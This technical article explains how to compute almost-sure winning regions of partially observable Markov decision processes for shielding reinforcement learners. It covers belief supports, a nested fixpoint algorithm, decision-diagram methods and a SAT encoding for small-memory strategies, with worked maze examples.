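# Computing almost-sure winning regions of partially observable decision processes to shield reinforcement learners

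## Hidden states, belief supports and the guarantee to be enforced

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. The agent learns by adjusting its rule for picking actions to increase its total reward. The usual measure of this total is the expected discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a factor $\gamma$ below one makes later rewards count for less.

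The agent begins without knowing what its actions do, so it has to try them out, often at random. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, point out that an exploring agent will inevitably pick some actions that harm it or its surroundings. This is tolerable in a game or simulator, but much less so on a road. Raising the penalty for a disaster doesn't prevent this, because the agent learns about the penalty by causing a disaster.

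*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) groups approaches to safe reinforcement learning into three types. Reward shaping includes safety preferences in the reward, and constrained optimisation adds separate costs that the agent must keep low. Both leave every action available. Shielding removes (or "masks") unsafe actions at run time, so the agent chooses only among the rest.

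Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought this last idea into reinforcement learning. They compute the shield before learning starts, from a safety requirement and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions at each step or check the action the learner chooses and replace it only if it would break the requirement. The computation has to look ahead. In their example of a car heading for a cliff, braking at the edge is too late, so the shield must keep the car out of every state from which the fall is unavoidable.

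In that setting the learner observes the current state. A robot with a short-range sensor often can't tell which of several states it is in, and the same action may be harmless in one and fatal in another.

### States, observations and a small maze

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for decisions under chance. It has a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,\alpha,s')$ is the probability that action $\alpha$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and the action.

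A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations and a function $\mathrm{obs}$ that assigns one of them to each state. The agent receives $\mathrm{obs}(s)$ instead of $s$. This definition also covers sensors that err at random, because a modeller can include the sensor reading in the state with only a polynomial increase in the model's size. The graph of the POMDP has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ labelled $\alpha$ wherever $P(s,\alpha,s')>0$, so it shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

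Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, explain their method on a maze of eleven cells. The maze is an old test problem, which the model collection *POMDP Example Domains* lists as McCallum's cheese maze. Five cells form the top row and three corridors hang from it:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

The agent's actions are moves to neighbouring cells in the four compass directions. Cell 10 is the goal, and the agent must never enter cell 9 or 11. It observes only which directions are open, so it cannot tell several of the cells apart.

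| Open directions | Cells |
|---|---|
| east, south | 1 |
| east, west | 2, 4 |
| east, west, south | 3 |
| west, south | 5 |
| north, south | 6, 7, 8 |
| north | 9, 10, 11 |

A strategy (many papers write "policy") maps the history of observations and actions to a choice of action, possibly a random one. Two histories that look the same to the agent must get the same choice. A memoryless strategy uses only the current observation. Small-memory strategies, also known as finite-state controllers, fall between strategies that use the full history and memoryless ones. They keep one of a small, fixed number of memory states and update it with each observation and action.

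A memoryless strategy is enough to reach a goal with certainty in an MDP, but not in the maze. An agent should go south from cell 7 but north from cells 6 and 8, where going south leads to a forbidden cell. All three cells give the same observation, so a memoryless strategy that is safe in 6 and 8 never goes south in 7.

### Beliefs and belief supports

What a history tells the agent about the hidden state fits into a probability distribution over states, the belief $b$. When the agent takes action $\alpha$ and then observes $z$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

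$$b'(s') = \frac{[\mathrm{obs}(s')=z]\,\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,\alpha,s')}{\sum_{t:\,\mathrm{obs}(t)=z}\ \sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,\alpha,t)}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the new state matches the observation and 0 otherwise. So the numerator propagates the old probabilities through the transitions and assigns zero to every state that doesn't match the observation. Dividing by the denominator, the probability of observing $z$, makes the remaining probabilities sum to one.

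This update needs exact transition probabilities, and designers of real systems rarely have them. A cruder record is the belief support, the set $B$ of states to which the belief gives positive probability, or in plain words all the states the system may be in. Its update needs only the graph:

$$B' = \{\, s' : \mathrm{obs}(s')=z \ \text{ and }\ P(s,\alpha,s')>0 \ \text{ for some } s\in B \,\}$$

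The new belief support consists of the states that match the observation and are possible successors of some state in $B$. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, use the same rule for games against an opponent and call the resulting set the player's knowledge.

Suppose that the agent starts in one of the three corridors of the maze, with support $\{6,7,8\}$, and goes north. The possible successors are 1, 3 and 5, which all look different, so the next observation identifies the state. If it is "east, west, south", the support becomes $\{3\}$. The agent then goes south and observes "north, south", as it did at the start, but the support is now $\{7\}$. South was unacceptable two moves ago, but it is now the right move because the history rules out 6 and 8.

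After the first observation, all states in a support share that observation, which limits how many supports can occur. The maze has 2,047 non-empty sets of cells, and only 20 of them consist of cells that share an observation. In general, though, the number of possible supports can grow exponentially with the number of states.

A belief can approach certainty while its support stays the same. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Tiger problem, a standard but simplistic benchmark in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and the agent may listen before opening one. If a growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time and the agent starts from even odds, one growl on the left raises the probability of "tiger on the left" to 0.85, a second raises it to about 0.97 and a third to about 0.995.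 The support stays at {left, right} because no number of noisy growls rules out a door.

### What winning means

The requirement that the shield has to enforce is a reach-avoid specification: a set AVOID of bad states and a set REACH of goal states, with no state in both. Junges and colleagues treat both kinds of state as absorbing, meaning that the system never leaves them. Write $\Pr_b^\sigma(X)$ for the probability that the system, started from belief $b$ and controlled by strategy $\sigma$, ever enters the set $X$. The strategy is winning from $b$ if

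$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\sigma(\mathrm{AVOID})=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_b^\sigma(\mathrm{REACH})=1.$$

A belief is winning if some strategy wins from it.

The second condition requires reaching the goal almost surely, that is, with probability one. This is weaker than reaching it surely, on every possible path. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) illustrates the difference with a two-state system that at each step moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put. The probability of having reached the goal after $n$ steps is $1-2^{-n}$, which tends to one, but there is still a path that stays put forever. A planner that treats chance as an opponent would therefore report failure. The limit is still one if the probability of staying is 2/3 or 3/4.

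The distinction disappears for the first condition, because entering a bad state takes finitely many steps and any finite path that the graph and the strategy permit has positive probability. Reaching AVOID with probability zero therefore means that no permitted path leads there.

Cells 2 and 4 of the maze both give the observation "east, west", but the way to the goal runs east from 2 and west from 4. A memoryless strategy might go east in cell 1, west in cell 5 and south in cells 3 and 7. If it always goes east on observing "east, west", an agent that starts in cell 5 moves between 5 and 4 forever. If it always goes west, an agent that starts in cell 1 moves between 1 and 2 forever. To reach the goal from both ends of the row, a memoryless strategy has to choose at random on that observation.

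With a fair coin, an agent starting in cell 1 moves to 2 and then has an even chance of stepping to 3. Otherwise it returns to 1 and tries again. The chance that it still hasn't reached cell 3 after $n$ tosses is $2^{-n}$, and it takes six moves on average to reach the goal. The path 1, 2, 1, 2, … is possible but has probability zero, so the strategy wins almost surely but not surely. A biased coin also works, as long as neither side has probability zero, though it slows the agent down when it starts from one end of the row.

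Here the coin replaces memory. An agent that tracks its support knows that it came from cell 1, so it must be in cell 2, not cell 4, and it always reaches the goal in four moves. If every move failed with some small probability and left the agent where it was, no strategy could rule out an endless run of failures, even with memory. Almost-sure reaching would then be the strongest possible guarantee, and it sets no upper limit on the number of steps.

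### Why the support settles the question

Whether a belief is winning depends on its support alone. Junges and colleagues state this as a lemma, and the reason is short. A strategy acts on observations and actions, so an agent can follow the same strategy whatever the initial odds were. The probability of any event $E$ is then an average over the states in which the system might have started:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\sigma(E) = \sum_{s\in \mathrm{supp}(b)} b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits_s^\sigma(E)$$

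An average with positive weights is zero only if every term is zero, and one only if every term is one. So $\sigma$ wins from $b$ exactly when it wins from each state in the support, and the sizes of the weights drop out. A second belief with the same support puts different positive weights on the same terms, and the same strategy wins from it. (The strategy has to be the same for all the states. A separate winning strategy for each state is not enough, as the agent doesn't know which one to follow.)

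We can therefore call a support winning. A winning region is a set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains every winning support. A shield allows an action only if every support that may follow it is in a winning region.

In the maze, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.98 to being in cell 7 and 0.01 each to cells 6 and 8. Going south would reach the goal 98 times out of 100, but the specification rules it out, just as it would at even odds. The support $\{6,7,8\}$ is still winning because the agent can go north first and find out where it is.

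The reduction to supports works for this kind of question, but Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that it fails for the question of whether the system can stay safe with *positive* probability. In their example, the system moves from state 0 to state 1 or state 2. State 2 repeats forever, state 1 can lead to an unsafe state 3, and the three safe states look alike. The system has a positive chance of staying safe, since it may enter state 2. But in a model that tracks supports, $\{1,2\}$ can always be followed by $\{3\}$, so a random walk through that model eventually takes this step with probability one. The support model does not record that a system which has stayed safe for a long time is probably in state 2.

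### What an algorithm can decide

One practical reason to require probability exactly one is that a lower threshold is hard to choose well when the model is itself a simplification, as Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies note. The stronger reason is computational. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, and Fijalkow and colleagues set out what is known, and for POMDPs in general the results are mixed.

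| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Can a strategy reach the goal with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can strategies reach it with probability arbitrarily close to one? | undecidable |
| What is the highest probability of reaching it, approximately? | no algorithm exists |
| What is the highest probability of staying safe forever, approximately? | an algorithm exists |
| Can a strategy earn a given total reward in a fixed number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |
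| What is the best discounted reward, approximately? | an algorithm exists |

A problem is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every input, however long it runs. Fijalkow and colleagues recall that no algorithm can tell POMDPs in which the best probability of reaching a goal exceeds 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3. The problem is undecidable even when the agent observes nothing. Such a POMDP is equivalent to a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that reads a word and accepts it with some probability, and no algorithm can decide whether some word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. With full observation, the best probability of reaching the goal can be computed in polynomial time.

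Discounted reward is a little easier to handle. Computing an exactly optimal strategy is undecidable in general, even with the complete model, but an optimal strategy can be approximated because rewards after the first $n$ steps contribute less and less as $n$ grows.

The first two rows of the table are easy to confuse, and the Tiger problem shows how they differ. By listening long enough, the agent can bring its probability of opening the right door arbitrarily close to one, but never to one, because both tiger positions are still in the support whenever it opens a door. The initial support is therefore not winning. The drawback of ignoring the sizes of probabilities is that the specification rejects a strategy that fails once in a billion runs along with one that fails half the time.

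In exchange, the problem becomes finite. There are at most $2^{|S|}-1$ supports, the graph of the POMDP determines the moves between them, and for almost-sure reaching the exact probabilities on those moves don't matter. Searching the graph of supports for the winning ones takes time polynomial in the size of that graph, and therefore exponential in the number of states.

EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and an EXPTIME-complete problem is one in this class that is at least as hard as every other. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger proved that almost-sure reachability in POMDPs is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. They also proved that winning strategies may need memory exponential in the number of states, enough in the worst case to track the belief support.

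## Computing the largest winning region exactly

An agent can track its belief support even when it doesn't know the state, so supports can serve as the states of a fully observable model, the belief-support MDP. This model has the same actions as the POMDP. Taking action $\alpha$ from support $B$ has one outcome for each observation $z$ that may follow, namely the set of all successors that show $z$. $\mathrm{Succ}(B,\alpha)$ denotes the set of these outcomes. In the maze, going south from $\{6,7,8\}$ has a single outcome, $\{9,10,11\}$.

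The word "full" matters because the written definition of Junges and colleagues links $B$ to every support that contains at least one successor. Read literally, this would let an agent go south from $\{6,7,8\}$ and arrive in $\{10\}$, as though it had learned that it started in cell 7. Their program, however, uses the full set. Each transition also needs a positive probability, but the exact probability doesn't matter in what follows.

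If $n_z$ states show observation $z$, the number of supports is

$$\sum_{z} \left(2^{n_z}-1\right).$$

For the maze this gives 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 7 + 7 = 20 supports. For a model with $n$ states, the number ranges from $n$, when all states look different, to $2^n-1$, when they all look alike. Thirty states have 70 supports if they form ten groups of three, but more than a billion if they form a single group.

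So the size of the largest group matters far more than the size of the model. One benchmark of Junges and colleagues, in which a robot must find the exit of a grid with fixed obstacles, has 65 states and 4 observations. Another, in which a robot keeps its distance from patrols, has 13,021 states and 8,584 observations. Both have about $2.9\times10^{17}$ supports, as many as a single group of 58 look-alike states would produce.

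### Two ways in which the support graph misleads

One approach is to treat the belief-support MDP like any other MDP. Junges and colleagues call a support bad if it contains any AVOID state, and a goal if all its states are in REACH. A standard algorithm then finds the supports from which the process can reach a goal support with probability one and never enter a bad one. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies describe the same method, as does *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) in a remark on how to compute its strategy. Taken literally, the method can include supports that are not winning and miss supports that are.

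Take again the two-state system that moves from $s$ to the goal $g$ with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise stays in $s$. The agent wins, but if $s$ and $g$ look alike, nothing tells it so. Its support changes from $\{s\}$ to $\{s,g\}$ and stays there, and $\{g\}$ never comes up. The algorithm finds no way to a goal support and reports that $\{s\}$ is losing. (It wouldn't help to count every support that contains a goal state as a goal, since a support made up of a goal and a dead end would then count as a success.)

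Giving the goal an observation of its own repairs that example but not the next one. Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ look alike, the goal and the bad state are both visible, and the agent has two actions:

| Action | From $s_1$ | From $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | stays in $s_1$ | goal with probability 1/2, otherwise stays in $s_2$ |
| $b$ | goal | bad state |

The agent wins from $\{s_1\}$ by playing $b$ and from $\{s_2\}$ by repeating $a$, but it can't win from $\{s_1,s_2\}$. If it only ever plays $a$, it never reaches the goal from $s_1$. If it switches to $b$ after $n$ failed attempts, it may still be in $s_2$, where $n$ failures in a row have positive probability $2^{-n}$.

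The support graph suggests otherwise. Action $a$ leads from $\{s_1,s_2\}$ either to the goal or back to $\{s_1,s_2\}$. In an MDP, the first outcome would have the same positive probability at every attempt, so repeated attempts would eventually succeed with probability one. In the POMDP, that probability falls because every failure makes $s_1$ more likely, which the support doesn't record. If the two states are equally likely at the start and the first $n-1$ attempts have failed, attempt $n$ succeeds with probability $1/(2^n+2)$, which gives 1/4, 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18 for the first four attempts. These chances shrink so fast that the probability of ever succeeding is only 1/2. The support model failed for the same reason on the question of staying safe with positive probability.

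If an algorithm overstates the winning region, the resulting shield still keeps the agent safe but may not ensure that it reaches the goal. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger show that the support model is exact for almost-sure safety, since any violation happens on a finite path. A shield built from the faulty region would block $b$ in $\{s_1,s_2\}$ and allow $a$, so the agent would never enter the bad state, but it might repeat $a$ forever and never reach the goal.

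### Following the state and the support together

The solution is to track the true state along with the support, which *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* does in its proofs. Suppose we already know the set of winning supports, and the agent chooses uniformly at random among the actions that a shield built from it allows. The pairs $(s,B)$ with $s\in B$ are then the states of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The agent sees only $B$, but a proof can use both $s$ and $B$. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this random strategy wins from every winning support, and that a strategy is not winning if it ever gives positive probability to an action that isn't allowed.

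Pairs $(s,B)$ of a state and a support also give an algorithm that doesn't require the winning supports in advance. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) describes this algorithm for POMDPs in which the current observation determines the support. Any POMDP can be converted to this form by using the pairs as states and letting the agent observe $B$. The steps for a reach-avoid specification are as follows.

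1. Let $W$ contain every support without an AVOID state.
2. For each $B$ in $W$, keep only the actions $\alpha$ with $\mathrm{Succ}(B,\alpha)\subseteq W$.
3. Build a graph of the pairs $(s,B)$ with $B$ in $W$. Draw an arrow from $(s,B)$ to $(s',B')$ if a kept action can take $s$ to $s'$ and $B'$ is the resulting support that contains $s'$.
4. Search backwards from the pairs whose state is in REACH, and mark every pair that has a path to one of them.
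5. Delete each support $B$ for which some pair $(s,B)$ has no mark. If this deletes anything, return to step 2. Otherwise $W$ is the maximal winning region.

To account for the hidden state, step 5 requires that the goal be reachable from every state in the support, not just some, using only actions that are safe in all of those states.

A set that an operation leaves unchanged is a fixpoint of the operation, and this procedure nests two of them. The outer loop starts with too many supports and shrinks to the greatest fixpoint, written $\nu$. The inner search starts with the goal pairs and grows to the least fixpoint, written $\mu$:

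$$W=\nu Z.\ \mathrm{ObsCover}\bigl(\mu X.\ T_Z\cup \mathrm{Apre}(Z,X)\bigr)$$

Here $T_Z$ contains the pairs with a support in $Z$ and a state in REACH. $\mathrm{Apre}(Z,X)$ contains the pairs from which some action is certain to keep the support in $Z$ and enters $X$ with positive probability. $\mathrm{ObsCover}(U)$ is the set of supports whose pairs all lie in $U$.

The procedure never deletes a winning support. Suppose that $W$ still contains every winning support and that a strategy $\sigma$ wins from $B$. Every support that may follow an action of $\sigma$ must be winning, because otherwise the system would enter a losing support with positive probability and fail from there with positive probability. Step 2 therefore keeps the actions that $\sigma$ uses. From each state $s$ in $B$, the strategy reaches the goal with probability one, so some finite path leads from $s$ to the goal through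 these actions. Step 4 therefore marks $(s,B)$ for every $s$ in $B$, and $B$ stays in $W$.

Conversely, every support that remains at the end is winning. Suppose the agent chooses at random among the kept actions. Its support never leaves $W$, so it never meets an AVOID state. Each of the $N$ remaining pairs has a path of at most $N$ steps to the goal. If $\varepsilon>0$ is the smallest probability of following such a path, the probability that the agent has not reached the goal after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

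The algorithm now handles both counterexamples correctly. In the first, the pair $(s,\{s,g\})$ has an arrow to $(g,\{s,g\})$, whose state is the goal, so $\{s\}$, $\{g\}$ and $\{s,g\}$ are all winning. In the second, step 2 removes $b$ from $\{s_1,s_2\}$ because $b$ may lead to the bad state. The only remaining arrow from $(s_1,\{s_1,s_2\})$ leads back to the same pair, so step 5 deletes the support.

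A small extension of the second example shows why the steps have to be repeated. Add a visible starting state 0 whose only action leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In the first round, $(0,\{0\})$ has a path to the goal through $s_2$, so $\{0\}$ stays in $W$. In the second round, $\{s_1,s_2\}$ is no longer in $W$, so step 2 removes the only action of $\{0\}$, and $\{0\}$ is removed from $W$ too. A third round changes nothing.

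### The maze in one round

The maze has 20 supports and 31 pairs. Step 1 leaves out the six supports that contain cell 9 or 11. The other 14 are $\{1\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{5\}$ and $\{10\}$, the three non-empty subsets of $\{2,4\}$, and the seven non-empty subsets of $\{6,7,8\}$.

Step 2 removes the action south from every support that contains cell 6 or 8. South remains available in $\{7\}$, where it leads to the goal. All other moves between the upper cells stay, even those that lead away from the goal. In $\{2,4\}$ the agent may go east or west, because after either move it can tell where it is.

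The backward search in step 4 starts from the pair $(10,\{10\})$ and marks the remaining pairs in order of their distance from it:

| Steps to the goal | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | cell 10 in $\{10\}$ |
| 1 | cell 7 in $\{7\}$ |
| 2 | cell 3 in $\{3\}$ |
| 3 | cells 2 and 4 in all their supports; cell 7 in $\{6,7\}$, $\{7,8\}$ and $\{6,7,8\}$ |
| 4 | cell 1 in $\{1\}$; cell 5 in $\{5\}$ |
| 5 | cells 6 and 8 in all their supports |

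Cell 7 appears twice because the distance depends on what the agent knows. With support $\{7\}$, the agent is one step from the goal, but with a larger support it must detour through cell 3. The search marks all 20 pairs that belong to the 14 supports, step 5 deletes nothing, and all 14 supports are winning.

### Storing only the largest supports

We do not need to list every member of a winning region, because if $B$ is winning, then so is every non-empty subset $B'$ of $B$. By the averaging argument for beliefs, a strategy that wins from $B$ wins from each state in $B$. It therefore wins from each state in $B'$, and so from $B'$ itself.

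A program therefore needs to store only the winning supports that have no winning superset. For the maze, it stores six supports instead of 14: $\{1\}$, $\{2,4\}$, $\{3\}$, $\{5\}$, $\{6,7,8\}$ and $\{10\}$. To test whether a support is winning, it checks whether one of the stored sets contains it.

The same holds for $W$ in every round of the procedure. A smaller support has smaller successor supports, so it keeps every action that the larger one keeps, and every marked path from the larger support has a counterpart from the smaller one. For pure safety, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger point to algorithms that work directly on such collections of largest sets.

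The union of two winning supports is not always winning. Junges and colleagues show that it is if a single strategy wins from both. In the second counterexample, $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$ are both winning but their union is not, because the two winning strategies choose different actions. One observation can therefore have several largest winning supports, in principle very many. A collection of subsets of 58 states in which no subset contains another can have about $3\times10^{16}$ members, so in the worst case the shortcut saves only a factor of about ten.

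### When the exact method is affordable

Each round takes time roughly proportional to the size of the pair graph, and every round but the last deletes at least one support. The total running time is therefore polynomial in the number of pairs, which is $\sum_z n_z 2^{n_z-1}$. Whether this is practical depends on how many states the agent may have to tell apart at once.

If the starting support is known, a program only needs to consider the supports reachable from it. An agent that starts the maze in $\{6,7,8\}$ can reach 13 of the 20 supports. In *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) report a running time that is exponential in the size of the largest reachable support rather than in the number of states. They address a harder problem, with requirements such as visiting several places in a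 given order or returning to a place infinitely often.

For some of these requirements, knowing the support isn't enough, so the strategies also record, for each state, whether the system would keep returning to it forever from the current situation. An earlier version of the method stored this for all states of the POMDP. The faster version stores it only for states in the current support, since the system can't be in any others. With this and a second reduction of the same kind, the program solved all the examples collected from the robotics literature.

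Some models have small groups by construction. In a multi-environment MDP, the agent sees its position but doesn't know which of $k$ versions of the environment it is in, and the version never changes. With $m$ positions, the model has $m$ groups of $k$ states each, and therefore $m(2^k-1)$ supports. A thousand positions and five versions give 31,000 supports, which a computer can easily handle. The set of versions that are still possible can only shrink, so a program can process the supports containing one version first, then those containing two, and so on. The second counterexample is a multi-environment MDP with two versions, so even this class needs the pairs.

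In other models, even the reachable supports are too numerous. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger construct a family of POMDPs from loops whose lengths are the first $n$ prime numbers. The system enters one loop at random, and all states look alike. The action "tick" moves the system one place along its loop. A second action leads to the goal from the last place of each loop and to a dead end from anywhere else. The agent can't tell which loop the system is in, so it has to wait until the system would be in the last place whichever loop it entered. This first happens after as many ticks as the product of the lengths.

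For loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the agent needs 30 ticks. For the first ten primes, the loops have a total of 129 states and the agent needs 6,469,693,230 ticks, with a different support after each one. An exact method that visits these supports one by one cannot be fast, even though the agent can win just by counting.

*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* also changes the loops so that each tick, like the final action, sends the system back to the start with probability 1/2. The agent must therefore complete a full count without being sent back. With loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the model has only 13 states, but the agent needs more than three billion steps on average to reach the goal. The starting support is still in the winning region.

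### Strong cyclic planning and decision diagrams

The theory of almost-sure reachability in POMDPs grew out of work on automata and games. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger credit the exponential-time upper bound to Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2008). Research on automated planning had already reached the same problem under the name strong cyclic planning. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) study it for fully observable systems in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but every execution can always still terminate, and if it does, it has achieved the goal. This corresponds to the requirement that every pair in the winning region has a path to the goal.

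Hidden states make the definition harder. Iocchi, Nardi and Rosati (2005), in *Generation of Strong Cyclic Plans with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, gave a technique for generating cyclic plans under partial observability. Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore (2006), in *Towards Strong Cyclic Planning under Partial Observability*, then worked out a formal definition and found several reasonable variants, which differ in how long after achieving the goal the agent may take to detect it. In the first counterexample, which is the extreme case, the agent achieves the goal and never finds out. The reach-avoid specification accepts this, but a robot that has to stop and report when it is done would need a stricter definition.

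The same three researchers followed this with a family of planning algorithms in *Strong Cyclic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2006). Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies describe strong cyclic planning as equivalent to almost-sure reachability, and note that planning researchers had implemented it with binary decision diagrams.

A binary decision diagram is a graph that stores a set of bit vectors. It tests one bit after another and merges branches that continue in the same way, so a set with a regular pattern needs few nodes however many vectors it contains. A support can be written as a bit vector with one bit per state. All $2.9\times10^{17}$ supports over a group of 58 states fit into a diagram with about 58 nodes, because the diagram excludes only the vector with no bit set.

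Junges and colleagues regard their own version as a reimplementation of this approach. Their program writes the belief-support MDP in JANI, a language for describing such models. It passes the description to Storm, a model checker, which is a program that computes where a model satisfies a specification. The description has a true/false variable for every state of the POMDP, plus one variable for the last action and one for the new observation. Each move of the agent becomes two steps:

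1. The agent picks an action, and the model draws an observation that at least one state in the support can produce. The model stores both.
2. A dummy action updates all the bits at once. The bit of $s'$ becomes true if $s'$ shows the stored observation and if the stored action can lead to it from some state whose bit was true before.

The observation needs its own step because all the bits must be updated for the same draw. JANI has features that would avoid this extra step, but as far as Junges and colleagues know, model checkers based on decision diagrams don't support them. Junges and colleagues also give every possible observation the same unspecified probability $p$, so that the diagrams have only three leaf values: 0, $p$ and 1.

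The description is short, with on the order of $|S|+|\Omega|^2 A$ transitions, where $\Omega$ is the set of observations and $A$ is the largest number of actions available at any of them. The diagrams Storm has to build from it can still be huge. A bit's new value depends on the old bits of all the states that lead to it, and with many such dependencies there may be few identical branches to merge. Storm finished only three of twelve benchmark instances within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

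Even a compact diagram doesn't always make the computation fast. In the loops of prime length, every combination of one place per loop eventually occurs, and the set of these combinations has a small diagram because its pattern is so simple. But an ordinary backward search moves one step at a time, so with ten loops it would need more than six billion iterations to get from the goal to the start.

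This version also tracks only supports, so it can make both of the errors described above. A corrected version would also have to store the hidden state, which takes about $\log_2|S|$ more bits, and check every state of a support before keeping that support. Junges and colleagues see the main weakness as the failure to use the structure of winning regions. The diagrams represent the support model efficiently, but the search has to process the whole model even when a very simple strategy would win. Methods based on SAT solvers start from the simple strategies instead.

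## Finding one small-memory strategy with a SAT solver

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies fix the size of the strategy and ask only whether some strategy of that size wins from a given start. Without building the belief-support MDP, they translate this question into a formula with true/false variables and pass it to a SAT solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

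### From probabilities to paths

A memoryless strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each observation. A SAT solver can't search over real numbers, but whether a strategy reaches the target almost surely depends only on which of these probabilities are zero.

Under a fixed memoryless strategy, the POMDP becomes a Markov chain on its states. The chain has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ if the strategy gives positive probability to an action that can lead from $s$ to $s'$. A finite chain reaches the goal with probability one exactly when every reachable state has a path to the goal. This depends only on the arrows, which stay the same when one positive probability is replaced by another.

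If some reachable state has no such path, the system enters that state with positive probability and never reaches the goal from there. If every reachable state has such a path, then each has one of at most $|S|$ steps, and the probability of never reaching the goal is zero by the same argument as for the exact method.

So it is enough to choose a non-empty set of actions for each observation and let the agent pick from it uniformly at random. In the maze this leaves 567 candidates. The condition applies to individual hidden states, so it avoids the mistake of the plain support graph. In the earlier example with the look-alike states $s_1$ and $s_2$, no memoryless strategy satisfies the condition, because the agent cannot reach the goal from $s_1$ without risking the bad state.

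A graph search can check a candidate in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies show that it is also NP-hard by adapting a known hardness proof for memoryless strategies in two-player games with partial observation. The games in that proof have no cycles, so every play is finite. Replacing the opponent with a fair random choice gives every play the opponent could have forced a positive probability, so winning almost surely means winning every play. The search for a memoryless strategy is therefore NP-complete. A polynomial-time translation of the general problem into SAT would prove that NP equals EXPTIME.

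### The formula

The encoding uses three groups of variables and a number $k$, the longest path to the goal that it considers.

| Variable | Meaning when true |
|---|---|
| $A_{s,\alpha}$ | the strategy plays action $\alpha$ in state $s$ with positive probability |
| $C_s$ | the system can reach state $s$ under the strategy |
| $P_{s,j}$ | under the strategy, a path of at most $j$ steps leads from $s$ to the goal |

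With $I$ for the starting state and $G$ for the goal, the constraints are as follows.

1. The strategy plays at least one action in every state: $\bigvee_{\alpha} A_{s,\alpha}$.
2. It makes equal choices for equal observations: $A_{s,\alpha}\leftrightarrow A_{t,\alpha}$ whenever $\mathrm{obs}(s)=\mathrm{obs}(t)$.
3. The reached states include the start, $C_I$, and are closed under transitions: $C_s\wedge A_{s,\alpha}\rightarrow C_{s'}$ whenever $P(s,\alpha,s')>0$.
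4. Every reached state has a path to the goal: $C_s\rightarrow P_{s,k}$.
5. $P_{G,j}$ is true for every $j$, and $P_{s,0}$ is false for every other state. For $j\ge 1$, a state has a path of at most $j$ steps if some played action can lead to a state with a path of at most $j-1$ steps:

$$P_{s,j}\leftrightarrow\bigvee_{\alpha}\Bigl(A_{s,\alpha}\wedge\bigvee_{s':\,P(s,\alpha,s')>0}P_{s',j-1}\Bigr)$$

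The list of clauses in the 2016 paper omits the requirement that $P_{s,0}$ be false outside the goal. Without it, a solver could set every $P$ variable to true and accept any strategy. The program must have included this requirement, because it finds some formulas unsatisfiable. Junges and colleagues write the requirement out in their version.

Constraint 3 lets the solver mark unreached states as reached, which is harmless because each extra mark only adds a requirement. The original encoding has no separate AVOID set. Bad states are absorbing and have no path to the goal, so constraint 4 already rules out reaching them. Junges and colleagues forbid bad states directly, allow several starting states, and make constraint 2 unnecessary by using one action variable per observation instead of one per state.

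SAT solvers take a conjunction of clauses, each a disjunction of variables and negated variables. The last constraint is nested more deeply, so Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies apply the standard Tseitin transformation, which gives each sub-formula its own variable and keeps the converted formula from becoming far larger than the original.

With $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the formula has $O(|S||\mathcal A|+|S|k)$ variables and $O(|S|^2|\mathcal A|k)$ clauses. For a fixed number of actions and $k=|S|$, the number of variables is quadratic in $|S|$ and the number of clauses is cubic. A more obvious encoding would have a variable for "the $j$-th state on the path from $s$ is $t$", which would make these numbers cubic and quartic. The variables $P_{s,j}$ save a factor of $|S|$ because they record only that a path exists, not which states lie on it.

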